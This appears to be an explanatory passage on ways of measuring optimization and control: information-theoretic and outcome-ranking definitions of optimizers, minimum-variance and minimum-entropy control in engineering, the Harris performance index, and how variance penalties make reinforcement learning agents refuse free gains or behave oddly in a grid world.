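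The theorem's lower limit on the information a player used can be far too low. *Proof Explained*, the sequel to the guide, analyzes a game in which a computer picks a random five-bit string and a player enters another. If the strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. B is 1 bit in this game. A player who sees the first four bits and guesses the last lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17. The theorem shows that this player used at least 1.17 bits of information, but the player actually used four. A player who sees the whole string and always enters it with every bit flipped has five bits of mutual information and removes no entropy.

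The definition of B is easy to misread because it covers every starting distribution, not just the actual one. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a 2023 post, argues that a single observed bit can allow arbitrarily many bits of optimization, but only if the world already contains something like a lock. For example, suppose a disk holds 20 random bits, and entering the correct one of two equally likely keys erases them. A blind guess succeeds half the time and removes 10 bits of entropy. A controller that knows the key removes 20, so one bit of observation lets it remove 10 more. This is consistent with the theorem because B also covers the starting distribution in which the first key is always correct, and from there a blind policy removes all 20 bits.

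The theorem covers only one step and only entropy. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent that collects rewards over many steps in an environment with n states and m actions. An onlooker initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. The paper proves that learning which deterministic policy is optimal gives the onlooker n log m bits of information about the environment. With eight states and two actions, there are 2⁸ = 256 such policies. By symmetry, each is equally likely to be optimal, so learning which one is provides 8 bits.

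This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, including one that favours the state everyone else considers worst. It also holds for passive policies. "Always take the first action" is one of the 256, so learning that it is optimal also provides 8 bits, even though an agent following it never needs to observe anything. The onlooker learns these 8 bits about the environment from the policy's optimality, and they don't show that the agent gathered any information.

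### Counting the better outcomes

Entropy is the same whether a system always ends in state 1 or always ends in state 8, so anyone looking for steering toward a goal has to specify which outcomes are better. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed ranking all possible outcomes and finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of this fraction is the number of bits of optimization. With eight outcomes, the best corresponds to log₂(8/1) = 3 bits, the second best to 2, and the worst to 0.

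Suppose state 1 is the best of the eight states and state 8 the worst. The controllers then compare as follows, with all figures in bits.

| Controller | Entropy removed | Mutual information | Average bits of optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Observes one bit, moves the system into states 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 1.85 |
| Observes one bit, moves the system into states 5–8 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
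| Observes three bits, moves the system to state 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Resets to state 1 without looking | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Resets to state 8 without looking | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Yudkowsky's measure can distinguish the good reset from the bad one, which entropy cannot do, but it doesn't distinguish the good reset from careful observation. It also gives some credit for doing nothing, because a good state sometimes occurs by chance.

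The measure also fails to distinguish a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from one that a robot carries there. If we divide the valley into 1,024 positions of equal size and rank them by depth, a ball that comes to rest in the deepest position scores 10 bits either way. Yudkowsky answers that we are justified in calling something an optimizer only when no simpler description will do. We can describe a coin that always lands heads without giving it a goal, and gravity explains the ball just as simply. But as Yudkowsky acknowledges, this criterion depends on what the observer can predict, so a robot might stop counting as an optimizer once an engineer understood it well enough.

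A high score is not always evidence of an optimizer. One commenter pointed out that if any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits suggests that no optimizer was at work.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) considers replacing the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives each outcome's probability if the agent doesn't act. The score depends on how likely an equally good result was by default. If the ball was certain to reach the bottom without the robot, the robot scores nothing. If obstacles would have stopped the ball seven times in eight, a robot that lifts it over them scores 3 bits. An idle robot would still average 0.375 bits, because the ball gets past the obstacles by itself one time in eight, whereas Ruffini's comparison with a switched-off regulator gives no credit for idleness. A commenter objected that finding the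 right default is essentially the entire problem. For example, if the robot's owner would have carried the ball down whenever the robot failed to, the default probability of success is 1, and the robot scores nothing for the same work.

### From a wide basin to a small target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. The definition applies to the whole system, including any controller inside it, and doesn't require comparing the result with a default. A satellite doesn't qualify, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess qualifies, because it still reaches the right answer if someone overwrites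 the guess halfway through.

A ball rolling into a valley also passes this test. Flint treats the difference between a ball on its own and a ball moved by a robot as one of degree. Gravity can correct for a change in the ball's position, but if someone builds a barrier across the slope, only the robot can get the ball past it. The system with the robot is also easier to retarget. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top of the hill, but no comparably small change would make the ball roll there by itself.

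In the eight-state example, suppose the controller with a three-bit sensor acts at every step. The system then returns to state 1 after any disturbance, so it is an optimizing system. A machine that presses the reset button at every step is also an optimizing system. The sensor-based controller is easier to retarget, since changing one number in its program makes state 5 the destination. But a machine with eight reset buttons, one for each state, would be just as easy to retarget and wouldn't observe anything, so retargetability doesn't require observation.

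Flint's "target" is an attractor, which an observer identifies from where the system goes, not from what anyone wants. Streets that fill with garbage again after every cleanup meet the definition as well as a thermostat does. A critical review under the essay noted that attractors are a standard idea in dynamical systems theory and that the definition omits learning. The reviewer argued that an agent can steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, runaway global warming would also count as optimization.

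### Bottle caps and livers

Some definitions call a system an optimizer if an objective reaches a much higher value than it would if the system were absent or acted randomly. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) gives a counterexample. Without its cap, a bottle would soon lose water to evaporation or spills. The cap keeps much more water inside, so it meets these definitions, but it is just a rigid object that somebody designed for this purpose.

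Daniel Filan conceded that Yudkowsky's preference for simpler descriptions keeps a bottle cap from counting as an optimizer, so he added a second case. His liver is complicated, and without it he would die and earn no money, but it still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

Flint replied that a capped bottle isn't an optimizing system because its target set is no smaller than its basin. Water that starts inside stays inside, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. On the liver example, Flint answered that a person earning money does form an optimizing system together with the economy, but that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This avoids the absurd conclusion about the liver, but it means giving up the question of which component is steering.

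Commenters under Filan's post tried to keep that question. One proposed that an optimizer must sense something's state, have at least two ways of affecting it, and connect the two so that an objective tends to rise. The bottle cap fails this test because it has no sensor and only one option, and the liver fails as an optimizer of bank balances because it senses blood, not bank balances. The eight-state controller with a sensor passes if it moves the system toward better states, and the reset button fails. Another commenter imagined a superintelligent cap with its own manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle despite determined attempts to remove it, whereas an ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances.

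Comparing outcomes with and without a system can also miss real steering. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well, unaware that the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, even though he is choosing his moves to win. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case correctly, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker.

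Filan prefers a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that someone could recognize an optimizer by inspecting its program without running it. In a later review of the bottle-cap post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

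## What does reducing variance achieve in engineering control?

Engineers who design a controller usually know what the process is for, so they choose the desired value, or set point, and have the controller reduce variation around it. For example, a paper machine has to produce paper of a stated basis weight (mass per square metre), and the controller adjusts the flow of pulp to keep the basis weight close to that value. Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish control engineer, applied this idea to a paper machine in 1967, and the method became known as minimum-variance control.

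### Deriving the law

Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, illustrates the method with a process that has only three coefficients. Let y(t) be the output's deviation from the set point at time t, and u(t) the controller's adjustment. Then

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t+1) + c·e(t)

Here a is the fraction of a deviation that carries over to the next step, and b is the strength of the adjustment. The random shocks e(t) are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The coefficient c, between −1 and 1, measures the after-effect of the previous shock.

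At time t the controller can calculate e(t) from past measurements and adjustments. The only unknown on the right-hand side is therefore e(t+1), which hasn't happened yet. Write m(t) for the known part, a·y(t) + c·e(t). Since the new shock is independent of everything before it, the expected squared deviation at the next step is

(m(t) + b·u(t))² + σ²

The controller cannot change σ², so the best it can do is make the bracket zero by choosing u(t) = −m(t)/b. Each deviation then consists only of the latest shock, so y(t) = e(t), and substituting this into m(t) gives the minimum-variance law:

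u(t) = −((a + c)/b)·y(t)

Suppose a = 0.9, b = 0.5, c = 0.3 and σ² = 1. Without control, the output variance is 8.58. With the law u(t) = −2.4·y(t), it falls to 1, the variance of the noise.

Delay raises this floor. Paper takes time to travel from the pulp inlet to the gauge, and if an adjustment needs one more step to act, the first deviation it can influence is y(t+2). Two shocks arrive in the meantime. Applying the process equation twice gives

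y(t+2) = (terms the controller knows or sets) + e(t+2) + (a + c)·e(t+1)

The lowest possible variance is now (1 + (a + c)²)σ², or 2.44 in the example. The effect of delay on this minimum varies widely between processes. In *Stochastic Control*, Poulsen (2005) shows that an extra step of delay raises it from σ² to 11.24σ² in one example and by only 30% in another. In simulations of the second example, the variance of the control signal fell to between 11% and 17% of its previous level.

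Despite its name, the method minimizes the output's mean squared error from a reference value, not its variance about its own mean. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, defines the criterion this way and treats the 1973 formulation by Åström and Björn Wittenmark as the case in which the reference is zero. The criterion therefore also penalizes an off-target mean. If a programmer added a constant 7.8 to every adjustment in the example, the output would settle 3 units too high. Its variance would still be 1, but the criterion would rise from 1 to 10.

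Åström and Wittenmark also showed that a controller can find this law without knowing the coefficients. Their self-tuning regulator estimates a and b while it runs and ignores c. Ignoring c biases the estimates, but if the regulator converges, it converges to the minimum-variance law. In the example, with b fixed at its true value of 0.5, the estimate of a converges to 1.2 instead of 0.9, and 1.2/0.5 is the correct gain.

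### What the lowest variance costs

The control signal in the example has a variance of 5.76, nearly six times that of the output. *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark (Ritschel, 2026), lists large control effort among the method's shortcomings, and in its worked example the formulas give a control variance about 13 times the output variance. *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques* (Harris and Seppala) says the problem is worst when a computer samples the process quickly relative to how fast the process responds. Each adjustment then has little time to act before the next measurement, so b is small, and the control law divides by b.

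Large corrections also make the controller sensitive to errors in its model. Suppose pulp flow affects the paper 50% more strongly than in the model, so that the true value of b is 0.75. Each correction then overshoots, and the output variance is 2.89 instead of 1. If the true value is 0.8, each overshoot is larger than the last and the process becomes unstable.

Minimum-variance control can make some processes unstable even with a perfect model. Suppose an adjustment acts twice as strongly one step later as it does at first, so that b·u(t) becomes b·(u(t) + 2u(t−1)). To hold the output steady, the controller must cancel the delayed effect of each adjustment with one twice as large in the opposite direction. An adjustment of 1 leads to −2, then 4, then −8, and reaches 1,024 after ten steps. The output's variance stays at its minimum until the actuator, such as a valve, reaches its limit.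 Control engineers call such a process non-minimum-phase, or say that it has an unstable inverse. *Finite Time Regret Bounds for Minimum Variance Control of Autoregressive Systems* (2023) therefore assumes a stable inverse, which the minimum-variance law needs to keep the control signal bounded. For processes without one, engineers can find the controller with the lowest variance among those that remain stable, but its variance is usually higher than the unrestricted minimum.

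### Penalizing control effort

*Design and Performance Analysis of a Class of Generalized Predictive Controllers* (2023) recounts how David Clarke addressed the unbounded signals by adding a weight on the control action. In the simplest version, the controller minimizes the expected value of y(t+1)² + ρ·u(t)² at each step. The best adjustment is then

u(t) = −b·m(t)/(b² + ρ)

With ρ = 0.25, this is half the original correction.

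| Controller | Output variance | Control variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.58 | 0 |
| Minimum variance | 1 | 5.76 |
| With an effort penalty of 0.25 | 1.45 | 1.81 |
| Minimum variance, one extra step of delay | 2.44 | 4.67 |

The penalty cuts control variance by 69% and raises output variance by 45%. It can also move the mean. If the process settles at zero without adjustment and the set point is 10, holding the output at 10 requires a constant nonzero adjustment, so the penalized controller lets the mean fall to 9.09. With a penalty of 25, the mean is only 0.91, and the controller is close to a passive policy. Ritschel describes the usual alternative of penalizing changes in the adjustment instead of its size. A constant adjustment then incurs no penalty, and the mean returns to the set point.

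A penalty on effort doesn't always make a controller safer. Åström warns that minimizing the cost one step at a time can produce an unstable system. For example, if a is 1.2, deviations grow by 20% per step without control. With b = 0.5 and an effort penalty of 1.5, the controller corrects so little that deviations still grow by about 3% per step. This happens because the one-step cost includes all of an adjustment's effort but only the first of the deviations it prevents. Minimizing the total cost over a long period avoids this problem.

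Uncertainty about the process has a similar effect to an effort penalty. Suppose the controller has an estimate of b with variance p. The expected squared deviation is then

(m + b̂·u)² + p·u² + σ²

where b̂ is the estimate. The second term is exactly an effort penalty of size p. If b̂ is 0.5 and p is 2.25, the best adjustment is a tenth of what it would be if b were known.

Smaller adjustments provide less information about b, which can make the estimate worse and the adjustments even smaller. Åström calls this the turn-off effect. The control signal stays at zero for long periods, so the controller has stopped controlling the process even though it is correctly minimizing next-step squared error. A dual controller plans several steps ahead and accounts for the value of learning about b, and it avoids the effect in simulations. In 1975 engineers could compute such a controller only for processes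 with one or two unknown coefficients.

### The Harris index

Most industrial controllers don't use the minimum-variance law directly. According to *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025), PID control and model predictive control are still the most widely used types. PID control responds to a deviation's current size, accumulated sum and rate of change, while model predictive control uses a model of the process to plan adjustments ahead. Minimum variance remains useful as a benchmark for both.

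The Harris index, named after the chemical engineer Thomas Harris, compares a control loop's variance with the lowest that its delay allows. Harris and Seppala give a version that is 0 for a loop at the minimum and approaches 1 as performance worsens:

index = 1 − (minimum variance)/(actual variance)

The uncontrolled process in the table has an index of 0.88, and the controller with the effort penalty has one of 0.31. The minimum-variance controller has an index of 0 with or without the extra delay, because the longer delay raises the benchmark to 2.44.

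Engineers can estimate the index from ordinary operating records without disturbing the process. No feedback controller can respond to a shock before the delay has passed, so the early part of each shock's effect is the same under every controller. An engineer fits a statistical model to the recorded deviations, calculates how a typical shock affects the output over time, and adds up the variance from the steps before any correction could take effect. Besides the records, the engineer needs to know only the length of the delay. Harris and Seppala apply related methods to four loops on an industrial distillation column, using about 5,000 one-minute samples. Only the feed-flow loop was close to its minimum variance. The other three oscillated strongly, one with a period of an hour.

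The index doesn't account for a constant error. Suppose a worn valve makes the paper 3 units too heavy but adds no variation. If the variance is 1 and the minimum possible is also 1, the loop has a perfect index of 0. Harris and Seppala recommend replacing the actual variance with the mean squared error, which is 10 here and raises the index to 0.9. They also note that a loop with an index of 0 can still fail to meet product requirements. In that case a better controller won't help, and the engineer has to shorten the delay or reduce the disturbances.

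Conversely, a loop with a poor score doesn't always need repair. The index doesn't measure control effort, so a loop may score badly because its designer chose gentler adjustments. A clearer case is a buffer tank, which exists to absorb surges in flow. Holding the tank's level constant would improve its score but pass every surge on to the next machine.

The basic index also assumes a single input and output, no limits on the adjustments and a process that doesn't change over time, as *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) points out. The paper's method instead compares several features of a controller's current performance with a record of acceptable performance. If the two differ too much, the method first adjusts the controller and builds a new process model only if that fails.

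### Moving the set point

Reducing variance is worth money when it lets a manufacturer run closer to a limit. Åström describes customers who reject a batch if too much of it falls outside agreed limits. The manufacturer therefore chooses a set point some distance inside the limit. With less variation, the set point can move closer to the limit without increasing the risk of rejection, which may save raw material or energy or increase production. Åström adds that steadier quality is also valuable in itself, but that this value is often very hard to express in money.

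Suppose a customer requires paper of at least 80 grams per square metre and the manufacturer allows a margin of three standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1 gram, the set point has to be 83. Halving the standard deviation allows a set point of 81.5, which saves 1.8% of the material. If the set point stays at 83, no material is saved, and the only gain is that the share of paper below the limit falls from about 0.13% to almost nothing, assuming a bell curve. Åström (1987) writes in *Papermaking* that improvements of even fractions of a percent in quality variables can bring substantial savings.

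If the mean is on the wrong side of the limit, reducing variation means that less of the product meets the limit. With a set point of 79 grams, 16% of the paper meets the requirement when the standard deviation is 1 gram, but only 2.3% does when it is half a gram.

Manufacturers judge process quality with a measure called Cpk, which depends on the process's mean as well as its spread. Cpk is the distance from the mean to the nearest specification limit, divided by three standard deviations, and is negative if the mean is outside the limits.

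| Mean | Standard deviation | Cpk |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 83 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 81.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 79 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 79 | 0.5 | −0.67 |

Moving the set point from 83 to 81.5 returns Cpk to its original value, because the manufacturer gives up the extra safety margin to make the paper more cheaply. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) uses Cpk to evaluate a predictive controller and cites 1.33, a margin of four standard deviations, as a typical benchmark. Over 16 test batches, the controller's predicted Cpk was significantly better than the historical record. This result compares predictions with past measurements, so it is weaker evidence than a trial with the controller running the plant.

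A margin in standard deviations also does not rule out a large error. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) points out that an error with the lowest possible variance can still follow a bell curve, so deviations of any size remain possible. For safety-critical systems, it suggests minimizing the largest possible deviation instead of the variance.

### Minimum-entropy control

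When a controller's output follows a bell curve, entropy depends only on the standard deviation and rises with it, so the controller that minimizes variance also minimizes entropy. For other distributions, minimizing one may not minimize the other. Hong Wang proposed minimizing the output's entropy in such cases in *Minimum entropy control of non-Gaussian dynamic stochastic systems* (2002). Yue and Wang extended the approach to the error between output and set point in *Minimum entropy control of closed-loop tracking errors for dynamic stochastic systems*, and showed that it reduces to minimum-variance control when the process is linear and the noise follows a bell curve.

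Adding a constant to the output does not change its entropy, so these controllers need a separate term for the mean. Zhou, Yue and Wang (2005), in *Mean and Entropy of B-Spline PDF Models*, write that minimizing entropy without first locating the output distribution "does not make sense in practice". Their objective is the sum of the squared distance of the mean from its target, the control effort and the entropy.

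The simulation shows why the first term is needed. The output distribution is made of three overlapping bumps of identical shape, centred at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the controller changes the weight of each. Entropy is lowest, at 0.72, when a single bump has all the weight, whichever bump that is, so without a target mean all three would be equally good choices. With a target mean of 1.5, the controller moved all the weight to the first bump.

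Even with the mean fixed at the target, minimizing entropy can favor a distribution with large errors. Suppose the target is 83 grams and a controller can produce either of two distributions. In the first, the paper weighs 82 or 84 grams with equal probability. In the second, it weighs 82 grams 98% of the time and 132 grams the rest of the time. Both average 83 grams. The second has lower entropy, 0.14 bits compared with 1 bit, but its mean squared error is 49, compared with 1. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with the mean fixed, the lowest-entropy distribution can be a lopsided mixture with a peak far from the rest.

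Ren, Zhang and colleagues, in *Double-Objective Optimal Control for Non-Gaussian Systems*, instead use the mean squared error as the second objective, which would penalize the 132-gram sheets heavily. They note that engineers usually choose the weights between objectives by trial and error. Their method avoids this by finding a range of compromises in which neither objective can improve without worsening the other. Someone still has to choose one of those compromises.

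Minimum-entropy control remains an option when the distribution of disturbances is unknown, as *Non-Gaussian Distribution Steering in Nonlinear Dynamics with Conjugate Unscented Transformation* (2025) explains in a review of methods for spaceflight problems. In *An Error-Entropy Minimization Algorithm for Tracking Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate the error distribution directly from samples.

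### Minimum error entropy

José Principe, a signal-processing researcher, and colleagues developed a similar criterion for training models to predict measurements. It minimizes the entropy of the prediction errors. *Revisiting the Robustness of the Minimum Error Entropy Criterion* (2023) explains that the usual version replaces ordinary entropy with quadratic Rényi entropy, which is easier to estimate from data. For N errors, the estimate is

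−log[(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(eᵢ − eⱼ)]

where κ is a bell-shaped function that is largest at zero. The formula contains only differences between errors, so a constant offset cancels out. Errors of 14.9, 15.0 and 15.1 have exactly the same estimated entropy as errors of −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

*Trimmed Minimum Error Entropy for Robust Online Regression* (2021) compares two ways to remove the offset. The simpler one adds the average of the measurements to the model's output. This works when the measurements are distributed symmetrically, but outliers can distort the average. For example, if nine measurements are 20 and a faulty sensor gives 120 for the tenth, the average is 30.

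The other method adds artificial errors of zero, called fiducial points, to the sample. The formula also compares each real error with these points, which pulls the most common error toward zero. More fiducial points strengthen this pull but make the entropy estimate less accurate.

A fixed reference distribution can also prevent the offset. *Deep regression learning from dependent observations with minimum error entropy principle* (2026) scores each error by its surprise under the true noise distribution, which the paper assumes is symmetric about zero. The average score is a cross-entropy. Because the noise distribution stays fixed when the predictions shift, an offset raises the average score by the KL divergence between the shifted and original noise distributions. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, an offset of 3 adds 4.5 in natural-logarithm units.

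"Minimum entropy" means something else in H-infinity control, the subject of a 1990 book by Denis Mustafa and Keith Glover. An H-infinity controller keeps the amplification of disturbances below a limit γ at every frequency. For a system with one input and one output, the "entropy" is a constant times the integral of −ln(1 − g²/γ²) over all frequencies, where g is the amplification at each frequency. The logarithmic term is 0.29 when amplification is half the limit and 3.9 when it is 99% of the limit. This entropy therefore measures how close the system comes to the limit across frequencies, not the entropy of an outcome distribution.

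## Why can a variance penalty make an agent turn down a free gain?

A paper mill's engineers know how heavy the sheets should be, so their controller can reduce variation around that weight. A reinforcement learning agent usually has no such target. It receives a reward, which may be negative, after each action, and it learns a policy that maximizes its total reward on average. Designers who also want the total to be predictable often subtract a multiple of its variance from its average. Harry Markowitz introduced this trade-off in 1952 for choosing investments, and researchers later extended it to sequences of decisions.

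If W is the total reward, the mean-variance objective is

E[W] − β·Var(W)

The penalty β is the amount of expected reward the agent will give up to remove one unit of variance. An agent with β = 0 is risk-neutral and considers only the mean.

### The free lottery ticket

Suppose someone offers an agent a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. The mean is 10 and the variance is 0.1 × 100² − 10² = 900. With a variance penalty of 0.02, the ticket scores 10 − 0.02 × 900 = −8. Declining scores 0, so the agent declines, even though it cannot lose anything by accepting. If it already held the ticket, it would even pay 7 to get rid of it, because a certain loss of 7 scores −7, which is higher than −8.

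The same agent would accept a ticket with a smaller prize. A ticket that pays 50 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 5, a variance of 225 and a score of 0.5. Raising the prize to 100 cuts the score to −8, even though it raises the reward in some cases and lowers it in none. A monotone criterion never falls after such a change, so the mean-variance objective is not monotone.

A short calculation shows where extra reward starts to count against the agent. Take an outcome with reward w and probability p, and let μ be the mean. Raising w by a small amount ε raises the mean by pε and the variance by about 2p(w − μ)ε, so the score changes by about

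pε[1 − 2β(w − μ)]

This is negative when w is more than 1/(2β) above the mean. With β = 0.02, the threshold is 25, and the prize of 100 is 90 above the mean. Improving a below-average outcome always helps, because it raises the mean and lowers the variance.

The threshold also depends on the units. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies the mean by 100 but the variance by 10,000. With a penalty of 0.02, an agent accepts a ticket with a one-dollar prize when the reward is in dollars but rejects it when the reward is in cents.

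Designers can instead set a limit on the variance and maximize the mean within it. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) consider this among several variants in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*. A limit can still make the agent turn down the ticket. If the limit is 450, the agent cannot always accept. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) prove in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that acting at random can help under such a limit. Here the agent's best option is to accept the ticket with probability 47%, which gives a mean of 4.7, less than half of what the ticket is worth.

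### Giving up a reward after good luck

With several successive decisions, an agent can also reduce variance by making good outcomes worse. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that a decision maker who receives unexpectedly large rewards early on may seek losses later. In one of their examples, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses whether to collect another 1. If it always collects, the total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it collects only after an initial 0, the total is always 1. With a variance penalty above 2, the best plan is to refuse the second reward whenever the first was 1.

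The agent has a reason to abandon this plan halfway through. Once it has received the first 1, it can add another with certainty. If it recalculates from that point, collecting has a higher mean than refusing and no variance, so it collects. The plan therefore works only if the agent commits to it in advance. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) traces this inconsistency to the fact that variance, unlike expected reward, does not add up over time. If X is what the agent has seen so far, then

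Var(W) = E[Var(W|X)] + Var(E[W|X])

The second term depends on how much the cases differ from one another, and in the example it accounts for all of the variance, 0.25. This term gives the agent the same incentive that mutual information gave the ferry captain.

A variance penalty breaks dynamic programming, the standard way to solve sequential problems. Dynamic programming finds the best last action in each state and then works backwards, but with the penalty, the best action after a lucky start depends on what the agent would have done after an unlucky one.

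Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove that finding an optimal policy can be computationally intractable. Their proof uses a game that ends immediately with a total of 0 half the time. Otherwise, the agent plays a series of rounds, each with its own stake, and chooses in each round whether to gain or lose that stake. The total has zero variance only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the agent has to split the stakes into two groups with equal sums. This problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. With stakes of 3, 5 and 8, the agent can eliminate the variance by gaining 8 and losing 3 and 5, but then it always finishes with 0. If it took every gain, it would finish with 16 half the time and 0 otherwise.

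### Getting stuck at a certain bad result

Exact solutions are hard to find, so many algorithms improve a policy in small steps until no small change helps. Tamar and colleagues take this approach, and an example in their paper shows how it can fail. An agent acts twice and collects 1 or −1 each time. It can guarantee a total of −2, 0 or 2, but any other average total requires random choices, which add variance. Suppose the agent starts with a guaranteed −2. If the weight on the variance penalty is above 0.5, making the better action slightly more likely lowers the score, so the agent stays at −2 even though a guaranteed 2 has the highest score.

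Ma, Ma and Xia (2022), in *A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes*, study the variance of individual rewards around their long-run mean. That mean depends on actions the agent hasn't taken yet, so the penalty on today's reward does too. They replace the mean with a fixed guess, which gives an ordinary problem, and then search for a better guess. Their value-iteration algorithm provably converges, but only to a local optimum. For example, if the agent currently earns nothing, the guess is 0. With a penalty of 0.02 times the squared difference from the guess, a certain reward of 100 scores 100 − 0.02 × 100² = −100. The agent turns down this free, certain gain, and the guess stays at 0. The guess acts as a set point based on the agent's own performance rather than on what the designer wants.

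Other algorithms avoid such traps. Xia and Ma (2023) present one that efficiently finds a globally optimal policy for a mean-variance problem. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) addresses total reward over a fixed number of steps, which it describes as a problem that had no efficient approach. But with a penalty of 0.02, even a globally optimal policy declines the lottery ticket.

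Ma and colleagues describe a 2016 algorithm by Li Xia that minimizes variance regardless of the mean. By that criterion, a guaranteed 0 is as good as a guaranteed 100, and both are better than the ticket. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* notes that many earlier studies instead maximized the mean first and used variance only to choose among the policies with the highest mean. An agent that follows this rule accepts the ticket, but it would also accept any amount of variance for the slightest increase in the mean.

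### Into the obstacle

In *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) tested a variance penalty in a small world where they could compute the optimal policies. They work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and banks care about when profits arrive as well as the total, so their penalty applies to each step's reward separately. It measures the reward's squared distance from the average reward at that step.

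An earlier measure used one average for all steps, which penalizes uneven rewards even when they are certain. An agent whose rewards always alternate between 0 and 10 has no variance under the new measure. The change helped in a simulated sale of a million shares over five days, where selling quickly lowers the price and selling slowly exposes the trader to market swings. Under the earlier measure, even extremely risk-averse traders never sold everything at once, because that would have concentrated the loss in the first step. They did sell everything at once under the new measure, as standard financial theory recommends.

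The second test used a grid world, where an agent moves between cells in any of eight directions. 8% of the time, it makes a random move instead. The reward is 35 for reaching the goal, −35 for hitting an obstacle, and −1 for any other step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or hits an obstacle, or after 35 steps. One would expect a risk-neutral agent to take the shortest path, and a risk-averse one to take a longer route that stays clear of the obstacles.

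With a low penalty, the agent took the shortest path, through a narrow corridor. With a high penalty, it headed straight into an obstacle.

Cacciamani and colleagues defend this as reasonable, and perhaps more coherent than the long detours other methods produce. They argue that a sufficiently risk-averse agent should care more about avoiding the obstacles than about reaching the goal. It would then wander near the edges of the grid for all 35 steps and score −35, or lower if a random move pushed it into an obstacle, so it may as well take the −35 immediately.

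The argument explains why the dive beats wandering, but it rules out the goal by assumption. The shortest path to the goal takes four moves and earns 32 if they all go as chosen, which happens in at least 72% of episodes. Even if every other episode ended with the worst possible total, −69, the mean would be about 3. The dive makes sense for an agent that cares only about the worst case, since any other plan carries some risk of finishing below the dive's −35. Any other agent that dives gives up a likely gain of 67 to avoid a small chance of losing somewhat more than 35.

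### Waiting beside the goal

Cacciamani and colleagues were less satisfied with the agents in between. These agents still went through the risky corridor, but they made two waiting moves and entered the goal on the sixth step, when they could have entered on the fourth.

A rough calculation shows why, if we ignore the obstacles and assume that each random move delays the agent by one step. An agent that hurries receives 35 on the fourth step in 72% of episodes and −1 in the rest, so the reward on that step has a variance of about 263. An agent that always waits until the sixth step has time to make up for earlier delays. It enters the goal on that step about 92% of the time, and the variance of the reward there is about 100. Waiting loses 2 points, but at 0.02 per unit of variance, it also reduces the penalty by more than 3.

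The waiting agent is therefore turning down an early 35 because not every episode can deliver it. Cacciamani and colleagues blamed this partly on the objective's lack of monotonicity, so they tried the smallest correction that restores it. The corrected score of a random reward X is the best mean-variance score available to an agent that may discard part of the reward:

max over Y ≥ 0 of { E[X − Y] − β·Var(X − Y) }

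For the lottery ticket, the best choice is to count only 27.8 of the prize. The mean is then 2.78, the variance is 69.4 and the score is 1.39, so the agent accepts the ticket. The agent ignores the rest of the prize only in the calculation, and would keep all the money if it won. But raising the prize, even to 1,000, doesn't change the score.

In the grid world, the correction had mixed results. Some fairly risk-averse agents now took a longer, safer route to the goal, but the most risk-averse still moved into an obstacle. At moderately low aversion, the agent made two unnecessary vertical moves before finishing, and at moderately high aversion it made a pointless horizontal round trip. Exponential utility, which values each extra unit of reward less than the one before, removed the round trips but left the unnecessary vertical moves at one level of aversion.

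The correction is monotone in each step's reward, but it doesn't rule out waiting, because waiting lowers the reward on one step and raises it on another. Cacciamani and colleagues suggest letting the agent hold back part of a reward and count it later. They couldn't test this because the extra choice made the problem infeasible to solve exactly. Their neural-network method could handle the larger problem, but it had trouble finding the odd detours even without that choice. They add that this may be an advantage, since an imprecise optimizer may return sensible policies. A better optimizer would remove that protection.

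### When the mean stays high

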